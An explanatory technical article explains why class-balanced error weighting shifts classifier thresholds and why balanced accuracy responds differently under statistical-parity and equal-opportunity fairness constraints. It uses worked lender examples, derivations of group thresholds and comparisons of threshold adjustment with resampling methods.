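# Why statistical parity and equal opportunity respond differently to class-balanced error weighting

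## Classes, groups and the two fairness constraints

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative, using their recorded features. Banks, employers and hospitals use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, who merits an interview or who has a disease. Because these predictions often determine who receives something of value, researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed constraints on how much the predictions may differ between groups, such as men and women. Statistical parity and equal opportunity are two of the best-known constraints. Anyone who trains a classifier under one of them must also choose which kind of error to minimise. When the data contain few positive cases, that choice can change the resulting classifier a great deal, and the size of the change may depend on the constraint.

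Income prediction is a common test case. The KDD Census-Income dataset, drawn from US population surveys of 1994 and 1995, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. High earners, the positive class, are rare among both men and women, but rarer among women. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 13,691 high earners among the men, about 10.03% of them, and 3,711 among the women, about 2.51%.

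The example below keeps those two features but uses rounder, invented numbers. A lender offers a line of credit to every applicant a classifier predicts will earn more than $50,000. There are 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and one in ten is a high earner.

### Four outcomes and the rates that follow

A high earner is a true positive (TP) if the classifier predicts positive and a false negative (FN) if it predicts negative. Any other applicant is a false positive (FP) if the classifier predicts positive and a true negative (TN) if it predicts negative.

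| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| False negatives | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| False positives | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| True negatives | 810 | 930 | 1,740 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 13% | 4% | 8.5% |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| True-negative rate | 95.3% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The base rate (π overall, π_a in group a) is the share of people who are actually positive. It is a property of the population, so the choice of classifier doesn't affect it. The selection rate is the share of people the classifier predicts positive, correctly or not. The true-positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of actual positives it predicts positive, and the true-negative rate, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of actual negatives it predicts negative.

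There are two natural ways to turn the mistakes into a single number. Ordinary error is the share of all predictions that are wrong:

ordinary error = (FN + FP) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Here that is 150 mistakes in 2,000 predictions, or 7.5%, which leaves an accuracy of 92.5%. Balanced error is the average of the error rates on the two classes:

balanced error = ½ × [FN / (TP + FN) + FP / (TN + FP)]

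The classifier gets 45% of the positives and 3.3% of the negatives wrong, so its balanced error is 24.2% and its balanced accuracy, one minus that figure, is 75.8%. Balanced accuracy can also be read as the accuracy the same classifier would have on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives (*Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability*, 2024).

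It is possible to mix the two. Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting*, use a weighting parameter c between 0 and 1:

c × balanced error + (1 − c) × ordinary error

The score equals the ordinary error at c = 0 and the balanced error at c = 1. The classifier in the table scores 15.8% at c = 0.5. If the two classes were the same size, the two errors would be equal for every classifier and c would make no difference. The effect of c therefore depends on class imbalance, meaning a base rate far from one half.

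### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Statistical parity holds when the classifier selects the same share of each group. With Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true class (1 for positive in both cases) and G for the group, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The true class Y does not appear in the condition for statistical parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists several other names for this condition in the literature, including demographic parity, equal acceptance rate and group fairness.

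Equal opportunity holds when the true-positive rates are the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, using loans as an example. People who will repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The condition does not restrict how the lender treats people who will default.

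When a condition fails, the difference between the two sides measures by how much. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, write both gaps as differences of counts from one table per group, which for the lender gives:

statistical-parity gap = (90 + 40) / 1,000 − (20 + 20) / 1,000 = 13% − 4% = 9 percentage points

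equal-opportunity gap = 90 / 150 − 20 / 50 = 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points

Some authors, including Iosifidis and colleagues, use false-negative rates instead. The classifier misses 40% of the high earners in group A and 60% in group B. The difference is again 20 points because a group's true-positive and false-negative rates always add up to 100%.

A classifier can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the lender had a perfect classifier. Both true-positive rates would be 100%, so the equal-opportunity gap would be zero, but the selection rates would equal the base rates, 15% and 5%. The statistical-parity gap would then be 10 points, larger than the flawed classifier's gap in the table. Hardt and colleagues criticize statistical parity because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

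Suppose the lender selects 100 people from each group, and 75 of those from group A and 40 of those from group B are high earners. Statistical parity holds. The true-positive rates are 75 / 150 = 50% for group A and 40 / 50 = 80% for group B, so the equal-opportunity gap is 30 percentage points in favour of group B, even though a much smaller share of the people selected from that group are high earners.

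Which constraint is appropriate depends largely on how much one trusts the recorded classes. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, suggests statistical parity for data with known biases, and equal opportunity when the historical data are useful and a missed positive does much more harm than an extra false positive.

### Why few positives matter

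A classifier that predicts negative for all of the lender's 2,000 applicants is right about the 1,800 negatives and wrong about the 200 positives, so its accuracy is 90%. Its true-positive rate is 0% and its true-negative rate is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin for each applicant. The statistical-parity gap is zero because the classifier selects 0% of each group, and the equal-opportunity gap is zero because it finds 0% of the high earners in each group.

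This useless classifier satisfies both constraints perfectly, and its accuracy is only 2.5 points lower than that of the classifier in the table. Its balanced accuracy is almost 26 points lower. Minimising ordinary error under a fairness constraint can therefore lead a learner to predict few or no positives, and Iosifidis and colleagues give this as their reason for adding balanced error to the objective.

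It happens with real data too. Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on the records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, where the positives are the clients who default. The model predicted that nobody would default. Its accuracy was 78.2%, its balanced accuracy was 50%, and both gaps between men and women were zero. On the census income data, the same method identified only 22.0% of the high-earning men and 18.3% of the high-earning women. Its accuracy was 94.7%, compared with about 93.9% for predicting everyone negative. The gaps were small, 2.0 points for statistical parity and 3.7 for equal opportunity, mostly because the model selected hardly anyone of either sex.

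The equal-opportunity gap is also harder to measure when there are few positives. In the lender's table, correctly identifying one more high earner in group B would raise that group's true-positive rate by 2 points, because the group has only 50 high earners, but would raise its selection rate by only a tenth of a point. If each group had only one positive, every true-positive rate would be either 0% or 100%, so the gap would be either 0 or 100 points.

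Brzezinski and colleagues studied this effect by listing every possible pair of group tables for a dataset of 56 cases, about 553 million in all. As positives became rarer, the share of tables with an equal-opportunity gap of exactly zero grew, while the share for statistical parity stayed nearly constant. This method treats every table as equally likely, which is not true of any real classifier, and they acknowledge that such a small dataset may exaggerate the effect. They also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from another census income dataset, varying the share of positives from 1% to 99%. The statistical-parity gap was among the steadiest of the six measures tested. The equal-opportunity gap became erratic when positives were scarce, which is unsurprising because a sample with 1% positives contains only 11 of them, and only a third of each sample was used for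 testing. A small change in the equal-opportunity gap on such data should not carry much weight.

Part of the gap may be real, however, and the imbalance may produce it. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) consider a classifier that minimises ordinary error and applies the same rule to both groups. They compare how it behaves on a population where group B has the lower base rate and after positives are added to group B until the base rates match. In the original population, the classifier predicts positive for a narrower range of features. If the positives just outside that range come disproportionately from group B, the narrowing lowers group B's true-positive rate more than group A's. Under some further conditions, they prove that the resulting gap has a lower bound that grows with the difference in base rates. The result depends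 on which positives lie near the boundary, so it shows that imbalance can produce a gap but does not cover every imbalanced population.

### Cost and response

Iosifidis and colleagues trained classifiers under each constraint on data with few positives, and changed the error weighting by raising c from 0 to 1. Balanced accuracy rose under equal opportunity, by about 8% in the example they report, but barely changed under statistical parity.

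Giving more weight to balanced error improved balanced accuracy under equal opportunity. The question is why it did not produce a similar improvement under statistical parity.

This is also different from the more familiar question of how much accuracy is lost by imposing a fairness constraint. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) define the training problem as finding the classifier with the lowest error among those that satisfy the constraint, which helps separate the two questions. They use ordinary error but note that their results hold for other error measures. The constraint determines which classifiers are allowed and the error weighting determines which of those is best, so either can change while the other stays fixed.

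Write B(K, c) for the balanced accuracy of the best classifier under constraint K at weighting c, and B(none, c) for the best classifier without a constraint. Then

cost of K at weighting c = B(none, c) − B(K, c)

response of K = B(K, 1) − B(K, 0)

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) analyses how much predictive performance a fairness requirement takes away, comparing a constrained classifier with an unconstrained one at the same weighting. The boosting result is about the response to weighting, which compares two classifiers under the same constraint at different weightings.

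Some invented figures show how much the accuracy lost to a constraint can differ from the response to c. Without a constraint, balanced accuracy is 70% at c = 0 and 80% at c = 1. Under a first constraint it is 74% and 75%, and under a second it is 68% and 78%. At c = 1, the first constraint lowers balanced accuracy by 5 points and the second by 2. The response, which is the change from c = 0 to c = 1, is 1 point under the first constraint and 10 under the second.

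At c = 0, balanced accuracy is 4 points higher with the first constraint than without it. This is possible because the learner minimises ordinary error at this setting, not balanced error. A constraint can never lower the minimum ordinary error, because it only removes options, but it can raise balanced accuracy if it happens to force more positive predictions.

The two quantities are linked by simple arithmetic:

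response of K = response without a constraint + cost of K at c = 0 − cost of K at c = 1

For the first constraint this is 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. A weak response alone therefore gives little indication of whether a constraint greatly reduces accuracy. It can mean that the constraint lowers balanced accuracy at c = 1, that it already raised balanced accuracy at c = 0, or both.

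## How class-balanced weighting lowers the decision threshold

Suppose there is no fairness constraint and we know each person's class probability η, the probability that someone with their features is positive. We then only need to choose the decision threshold τ, the value η must reach for the classifier to predict positive. When positives are rare, raising c lowers τ, so the classifier selects more people.

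### Deriving the threshold

Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, 200 are high earners and 1,800 are not. Every mistake adds 1/2,000 to the ordinary error. In the balanced error, a missed high earner adds ½ × 1/200 = 1/400 and a false positive adds ½ × 1/1,800 = 1/3,600, so one missed high earner counts as much as nine false positives.

Multiplying these amounts by the number of people gives costs that do not depend on the size of the population. Mixing the two errors with weights c and 1 − c then gives

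cost of a missed positive = (1 − c) + c / (2π)

cost of a false positive = (1 − c) + c / (2(1 − π))

If the classifier predicts negative for a person with class probability η, it misses a positive with probability η. If it predicts positive, it makes a false positive with probability 1 − η. Predicting positive has the lower expected cost when

η × cost of a missed positive > (1 − η) × cost of a false positive

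Solving for η gives the threshold:

τ = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a missed positive)

At c = 0 both error weights are 1, so τ = 1/2. At c = 1 the weights are 1/(2π) and 1/(2(1 − π)), so τ = π. The classifier with the lowest balanced error therefore predicts positive for everyone who is more likely than average to be positive. With a base rate of 10%, it predicts positive even for an applicant with an 11% chance of being a high earner.

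Menon and Williamson describe the same endpoint using cost-sensitive error, in which one parameter sets the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. The best threshold equals that parameter, and setting the parameter to the base rate makes the error a rescaled version of balanced error.

The formula uses the true η, which a real classifier can only estimate. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, checked the c = 1 case with TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained neural network that takes a table's labelled rows as input and predicts new rows without further training. On a dataset of chess endgames, they set the share of positives to 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and tried a range of thresholds for each. Balanced accuracy peaked at approximately τ = π for all four shares.

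### How far the threshold moves

With π = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a missed positive has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5/0.2 = 3 and a false positive has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5/1.8 ≈ 0.78. The threshold is 0.78/3.78, or about 0.21, so applying half the weighting moves it almost three quarters of the way from 0.5 to 0.1.

The effect on balanced accuracy can be even more front-loaded. Suppose the classifier gives each applicant a score, and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 for high earners and 0 for everyone else. With a base rate of 10%, the best thresholds give these results:

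| c | τ | Selection rate | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.2% | 46.1% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 14.1% | 71.8% | 92.3% | 90.2% | 82.0% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 22.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Raising c from 0 to 0.5 increases balanced accuracy by almost 10 points and lowers accuracy by about 3 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases balanced accuracy by only 2 more points and lowers accuracy by another 6. The gain in balanced accuracy shrinks because selecting one more person changes its expected value in proportion to η − π, so people whose class probability η is barely above the base rate π add very little.

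The selection rate more than triples between c = 0 and c = 1, although the scores stay the same. The weighting changes only how many applicants the lender selects and does not make the classifier any better at telling high earners from other applicants.

The class ratios that Iosifidis and colleagues report for their four datasets give the following thresholds. The positives are high earners in Adult and KDD census, customers who subscribe to a term deposit in Bank, and people re-arrested within two years in Compas.

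| Dataset | Positives : negatives | τ at c = 0 | τ at c = 0.2 | τ at c = 0.5 | τ at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 1 : 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adult | 1 : 3.03 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Bank | 1 : 7.57 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| KDD census | 1 : 15.11 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Compas should hardly respond to c. Only people with a class probability between 0.47 and 0.50 get a different prediction, and each changed prediction adds little to balanced accuracy because these probabilities are so close to the base rate. In the example with normally distributed scores, replacing the 10% base rate with that of Compas shrinks the gain in balanced accuracy from 12 points to less than a tenth of a point. With the base rate of KDD census, the gain is about 17 points.

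A low base rate makes a large response possible but does not guarantee one, because the size of the response also depends on where people's class probabilities lie. If nobody in KDD census had a class probability between 0.06 and 0.50, moving the threshold across that range would change no predictions.

### Ways of balancing the classes

The derivation changes the threshold directly, but there are several other places to introduce class balance. One is the training loss, the quantity a learner minimises. Each positive example gets the cost of a missed positive as its weight, each negative example gets the cost of a false positive, and the classifier keeps its usual cut-off of 1/2. A learner with enough data and a flexible enough model then estimates a distorted class probability:

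η′ = η × cost of a missed positive / [η × cost of a missed positive + (1 − η) × cost of a false positive]

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when η exceeds τ, so the weighted classifier makes the same decisions as an unweighted one with threshold τ. These weights depend only on the class, whereas weights for each combination of group and class can also equalise the groups' base rates.

Resampling changes the training data instead. Undersampling discards negatives at random, and oversampling duplicates positives. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that for a standard learner with a cut-off of 1/2 to make the best cost-sensitive decisions, the number of negatives must be multiplied by τ / (1 − τ). The lender would keep 200 of the 1,800 negatives for c = 1, and about 467 for c = 0.5.

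SMOTE, the best-known method for creating synthetic examples, picks a positive example and one of its nearest positive neighbours and places a new positive at a random point on the line between them. This changes both the share of positives and their distribution. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work showing that the generated points do not in general follow the distribution of the real positives. So even with unlimited data, SMOTE need not lead to the same decisions as a threshold of τ.

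Another option is to train several classifiers and use c only to choose between them. The lender's original classifier has an ordinary error of 7.5% and a balanced error of 24.2%. An alternative that finds 80% of high earners and correctly rejects 88% of the others has an ordinary error of 12.8% and a balanced error of 16%. The original has the lower score until c reaches about 0.39, after which the alternative does. Raising c from 0.4 to 1 therefore doesn't change which classifier is chosen, whereas a movable threshold would keep falling. Selection can match a threshold change only if a suitable classifier is among the candidates.

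Iosifidis and colleagues use c this way in AdaFair, a boosting method that trains a sequence of small decision trees and uses c to decide how many to keep. They had also tried class-specific costs during training, but combining these with their fairness costs made the model unstable.

### What happens to the probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the people it gives a 30% probability are positive. Full class weighting distorts these probabilities by design, while moving the threshold doesn't change them. With a base rate of 10%, full weighting turns a probability of 10% into 50%, and 30% into about 79%. A lender that set interest rates from the weighted probabilities would badly misjudge its applicants.

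If the learner has fully absorbed the new class balance, a formula can reverse the distortion. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives it as

corrected p = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × s]

where r is the true share of positives divided by their share in the training data, and s is the same ratio for negatives. For the lender, r = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and s = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which turns 79% back into 30%.

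In practice, class balancing does not always shift a model's probabilities as much as theory predicts. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, on five datasets and measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On a sample of the Adult dataset, the error was 0.022 without balancing, 0.039 with class weights, 0.050 with random oversampling and 0.123 with random undersampling. In theory, all three methods should distort the probabilities equally. Weights and duplicates probably have a smaller effect because a fully grown tree keeps splitting the data until each final branch contains a single class, and the proportions within such a branch stay the same however much its examples weigh. Elkan argued in 2001 that changing the class balance has little effect on standard decision-tree methods.

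This may also help explain why the correction failed in Liu's test on SMOTE. With gradient boosting, it changed the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, and on Adult it raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that it failed because SMOTE changes the distribution of the positives. But the formula reverses the whole change in class balance, so it would also overcorrect if the trees absorbed only part of that change. Recalibrating on held-out data, which doesn't assume that the positives kept their distribution or that the trees fully absorbed the new balance, reduced the average error to 0.026.

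Undersampling also throws data away. On Liu's most imbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives per positive, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a balanced random subsample of the same size gave 0.397. But undersampling itself produces a balanced random subsample, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of rebalancing.

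### Does resampling add anything to a lower threshold?

For models that already perform well on tabular data, most recent comparisons suggest that rebalancing the classes adds little. Intharah and colleagues ran six learners on more than 100 datasets, with and without SMOTE. SMOTE raised the G-mean, the geometric mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, in 83.5% of dataset-learner pairs. The G-mean is closely related to balanced accuracy. SMOTE raised ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, in only 49.7% of pairs. Because ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold, we would expect this pattern if SMOTE mostly moves the operating point and does little to improve the ranking.

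With random forests and gradient boosting, adjusting the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE by a median of about 0.04 in G-mean, and class weights did about as well as SMOTE. The threshold result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the threshold to maximise G-mean but used the standard cut-off with SMOTE. For both learners, ROC-AUC was no different with SMOTE than without resampling, which is stronger evidence.

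McDowell and colleagues measured balanced accuracy itself, with TabPFN-2.5 on 11 datasets that they made imbalanced to varying degrees. The averages include training sets of 100 to 1,000 examples with 5% to 30% positives:

| Method | Adult | Bank | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Threshold set to π | 79.5% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Undersampling | 78.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
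| Random oversampling | 57.8% | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| Synthetic positives | 66.4% | 65.2% | 69.1% |

Oversampling worsened the results, and McDowell and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting the repeated examples. This may be specific to such networks, which take the training examples directly as input.

*Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, found that resampling did not improve ROC-AUC for most tasks and often made the probability estimates worse. It also notes that adjusting the threshold of a calibrated model can achieve many of the benefits attributed to resampling.

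In an older benchmark that Intharah and colleagues review, however, Kovács (2019) found that SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881, which changing the threshold could not do. The gain may be limited to weaker learners, since the benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles.

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested threshold adjustment with and without SMOTE on 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial. The measure was F1, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Adjusting the threshold alone raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and adding SMOTE increased the gain to 0.076. All of the extra gain came from one of the four model types, a small neural network, whose gain rose from 0.035 to 0.170. For logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, adjusting the threshold alone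 worked better than combining it with SMOTE.

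## What each constraint fixes and what it leaves free

Without a fairness constraint, one decision threshold τ applies to everyone. Under statistical parity or equal opportunity, the best classifier that may use group membership has a separate threshold for each group, θ_A and θ_B. Each constraint determines one threshold once the other is chosen. But a pair of low thresholds and a pair of high ones can both satisfy the constraint, and the best pair depends on the error weighting c.

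Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove that simple cut-offs remain optimal under both constraints. This is not true of every fairness criterion. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that if positive predictions must be correct equally often in each group, the best rule may include an upper threshold, which rejects the people with the highest class probabilities.

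### Putting a price on the gap

On average, selecting someone with class probability η lowers the weighted error by an amount proportional to η − τ.

Suppose a single threshold would select a larger share of group A than of group B, but the classifier must satisfy statistical parity. Using the method of Lagrange multipliers, we subtract λ times the gap in selection rates from the classifier's benefit, find the classifier that maximizes the result, and adjust λ until the gap closes.

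With N people in total, group a has N × p_a members, where p_a is its share of the population. Selecting one more member of group A widens the gap by 1/(N × p_A), and selecting one more member of group B narrows it by 1/(N × p_B). The net benefit of selecting someone is then proportional to η − τ − λ/p_A in group A and to η − τ + λ/p_B in group B. Setting these to zero gives the thresholds:

θ_A = τ + λ/p_A

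θ_B = τ − λ/p_B

More compactly, θ_a = τ + s_a × λ/p_a, where s_a is +1 for the group whose rate must come down and −1 for the other group. The shift is additive and larger for the smaller group. If group B makes up a tenth of the population, its threshold moves nine times as far as group A's. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, attribute the dependence on group size to the need to preserve accuracy, because moving a large group's threshold changes the predictions for more people.

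Under equal opportunity, only positives count towards the gap. Group a has N × p_a × π_a of them, so selecting someone with class probability η raises the group's true-positive rate by η/(N × p_a × π_a) on average. The price is now proportional to η, and the net benefit is

η − τ − s_a × λ × η/(p_a × π_a)

Setting this to zero gives

θ_a = τ / [1 − s_a × λ/(p_a × π_a)]

This correction multiplies τ instead of adding to it, and its size depends on the number of positives in the group rather than the total number of members.

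For example, c ≈ 0.26 gives the lender a τ of 0.3. Its two groups are the same size, and group A has three quarters of the high earners. If λ = 0.1 closes the selection-rate gap, the thresholds under statistical parity are 0.5 for group A and 0.1 for group B. If λ = 0.0125 closes the gap in true-positive rates, the thresholds under equal opportunity are 0.36 and 0.2.

The two constraints can move a group's threshold in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues describe populations where, without a constraint, the group with the lower selection rate has the higher true-positive rate. Statistical parity then lowers that group's threshold, while equal opportunity raises it. The right λ also changes with c, because the gap it has to close depends on τ.

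Both formulas agree with published results. Menon and Williamson derive an additive correction for statistical parity and a multiplicative one for equal opportunity. Their version has an extra cost parameter for the fairness measure. Setting it to group A's share of the population, or to its share of the positives under equal opportunity, and rescaling λ gives the thresholds above. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the same thresholds for any relative cost of the two mistakes, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given false-alarm rate. One summary of the ordinary-error case in that paper prints the statistical-parity shift as twice what its theorem gives, which looks like a typo. The correct version appears in a companion paper,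 *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024).

Zeng and colleagues also allow a small gap to remain. The thresholds keep the same form, but λ is closer to zero.

### The free level

Liu and colleagues plot each pair of thresholds as a point on a graph, with group A's selection rate on one axis and group B's on the other. Statistical parity holds along a straight diagonal line, and equal opportunity holds along a curve whose shape depends on how well the scores identify the positives in each group. Both run from the corner where the lender selects nobody to the corner where it selects everybody.

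Statistical parity requires groups to have equal selection rates but leaves the common rate free. Equal opportunity does the same for true-positive rates. The error weighting sets the common rate in each case, so changing the weighting parameter c can affect the outcome under either constraint.

Two rules locate the best level. Write q_a for group a's share of all the positives, which equals p_a × π_a/π. Then

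under statistical parity: p_A × θ_A + p_B × θ_B = τ

under equal opportunity: q_A/θ_A + q_B/θ_B = 1/τ

Under statistical parity, the average of the thresholds, weighted by group size, equals τ. When we multiply each threshold by its group's share and add the results, the shifts of +λ and −λ cancel. The lender's two groups are equal in size and have thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, which average to τ = 0.3. Under equal opportunity, the harmonic mean of the thresholds, weighted by each group's share of the positives, equals τ. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. The lender's thresholds are now 0.36 and 0.2, and 0.75/0.36 + 0.25/0.2 is about 3.33, or 1/0.3.

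Neither rule appears in these papers, but both follow from their results. Liu and colleagues give conditions for the best common selection rate and the best common true-positive rate. These conditions reduce to the two rules when the benefit of selecting someone is proportional to η − τ. For statistical parity with ordinary error, Zeng and colleagues show that the corrections cancel for any number of groups, which implies a size-weighted average of 1/2. Both rules also hold when a small gap remains, because the terms in λ cancel for any value of λ.

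The rules assume that class probabilities vary continuously. If many people share the same class probability, the best classifier may have to choose at random among those exactly at the threshold. The rules also assume that the best level lies between selecting nobody and selecting everybody, which can fail when positives are rare. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the highest class probability is 0.8 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The average threshold under statistical parity is then at most 0.475. At c = 0, τ is 0.5, so the best classifier under statistical parity selects nobody, although an unconstrained one would select the people in group A with class probabilities above 0.5. If group A has three quarters of the positives, the harmonic mean is at most about 0.38, so the best classifier under equal opportunity also selects nobody.

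When positives are rare, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers τ from 1/2 to π, so the average threshold must also fall. Both groups' thresholds fall, because moving up the line or the curve raises both selection rates.

The level also depends on the groups' relative sizes. Liu and colleagues show that as the group with the lower unconstrained selection rate becomes a smaller share of the population, the common selection rate under statistical parity approaches the rate the lender would choose for the other group. They prove a similar result for equal opportunity.

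### How the extra selections divide between the groups

Raising the common selection rate by one percentage point means selecting ten more people from each of the lender's groups, because each has 1,000 members. Raising the common true-positive rate by two points means finding three more high earners in group A, which has 150, and one more in group B, which has 50. At the thresholds in the example, these steps have the following effects:

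| | Statistical parity: selection rate up 1 point | Equal opportunity: true-positive rate up 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in group A | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Threshold in group B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Extra selections in group A | 10 | 8.3 |
| Extra selections in group B | 10 | 5 |
| Extra high earners in group A | 5 | 3 |
| Extra high earners in group B | 1 | 1 |
| High earners among the extra selections | 30% | 30% |

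Under statistical parity, half of the extra selections come from group B, although only one in ten of those is a high earner. The split depends only on group size, so it stays the same however few high earners remain in group B. Under equal opportunity, the extra high earners are split in proportion to each group's number of high earners. Group B supplies a quarter of them and about 38% of all extra selections (5 of 13.3).

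Equal opportunity is not the easier constraint in every population. At a threshold of θ_a, finding one more positive takes 1/θ_a selections on average. If group B's high earners were hard to tell from its other members and its threshold were 0.05, finding one more would take 20 selections, and equal opportunity would require all 20 before the common true-positive rate could rise by two points. Statistical parity only requires selecting the same number of people from each of two equal-sized groups, whether or not any of them are high earners.

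The bottom row of the table is the same for both constraints because it restates the averaging rules. The lender should raise the level until the share of high earners among the next people selected falls to τ, which happens sooner when the mix of people includes fewer high earners.

### From selections to balanced accuracy

Selecting one more person changes balanced accuracy in proportion to η − π. The people who join the selection as the threshold passes τ have an average class probability of τ, so on average each adds an amount proportional to τ − π. This is true under statistical parity, equal opportunity and no constraint, and the three differ only in how many people join.

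Adding up these gains as τ falls from 1/2 to π gives a formula for the response, the change in balanced accuracy between c = 0 and c = 1:

response of K = average rise in the overall selection rate × (1/2 − π) / (2π(1 − π))

The average weights all values of τ between 1/2 and π equally, and the rise is measured from the selection rate at c = 0. With a base rate of 10%, the multiplier is 2.22. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and no constraint, the average rise in the selection rate is 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.22 gives 12 points, which matches the gain in balanced accuracy found there.

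The multiplier is about 3.8 at the base rate of KDD census but only 0.06 at the base rate of Compas, so even a large difference in the number of extra selections would barely matter on Compas.

For ideal classifiers, then, a weaker response under statistical parity means that lowering τ selects fewer additional people. One possible reason is that few people are near one of the thresholds. To raise the common selection rate by one percentage point, each threshold has to fall far enough to take in another 1% of its group. If few members of group B have class probabilities just below θ_B, that threshold has to fall a long way, so the average threshold reaches τ after only a small rise in the selection rate.

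An ideal classifier's response cannot be negative, because at c = 1 it has the highest balanced accuracy that the constraint allows. This is not guaranteed for a trained classifier, because its class probabilities are estimates and its training may not find the best thresholds.

### When the classifier cannot use group membership

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat people differently because of it. Liu and colleagues note that this may face legal challenges. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best classifier for the case where group membership is available for training but not for prediction.

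The threshold then varies from person to person. Let g be the probability that someone with a given set of features belongs to group A, where A is still the group whose rate must come down. Under statistical parity, that person's threshold is

θ = τ + λ × (g − p_A) / (p_A × p_B)

If someone's group can't be predicted at all from the features, g equals p_A and the threshold is τ. If it can be predicted with certainty, the formula gives the same two thresholds as before. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) therefore treats using group membership as a special case where the probability is always 0 or 1.

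Under equal opportunity, the relevant probability is h, the chance that a positive with those features belongs to group A:

θ = τ / [1 − λ × (h − q_A) / (π × q_A × q_B)]

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the approach to several sensitive features at once, such as sex and race. The correction then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group.

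The classifier no longer ranks people within a group purely by class probability. Suppose the groups are the same size, τ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. An applicant with features typical of group A (g = 0.75) faces a threshold of 0.4, while one with g = 0.25 faces a threshold of 0.2. The lender would reject the first applicant with a class probability of 0.35 and accept the second with 0.25, even if both belonged to group B.

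Like any constraint, this restriction cannot lower the minimum weighted error, but it still leaves the level free. Statistical parity allows any common selection rate, and equal opportunity any common true-positive rate. The averaging rules no longer apply as written because a group has no single threshold. The formula for the response still holds, since it requires only that the classifier be the best one available at each τ.

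### Choosing the objective and the constraint separately

Post-processing tools adjust the thresholds of a trained model. Fairlearn's tool, ThresholdOptimizer, has separate settings for the constraint and the measure to maximise. An example in the Fairlearn user guide maximises balanced accuracy while requiring equal true-positive rates. A user can therefore estimate the effect of class-balanced weighting by keeping the constraint fixed and running the tool twice, once to maximise accuracy and once to maximise balanced accuracy.

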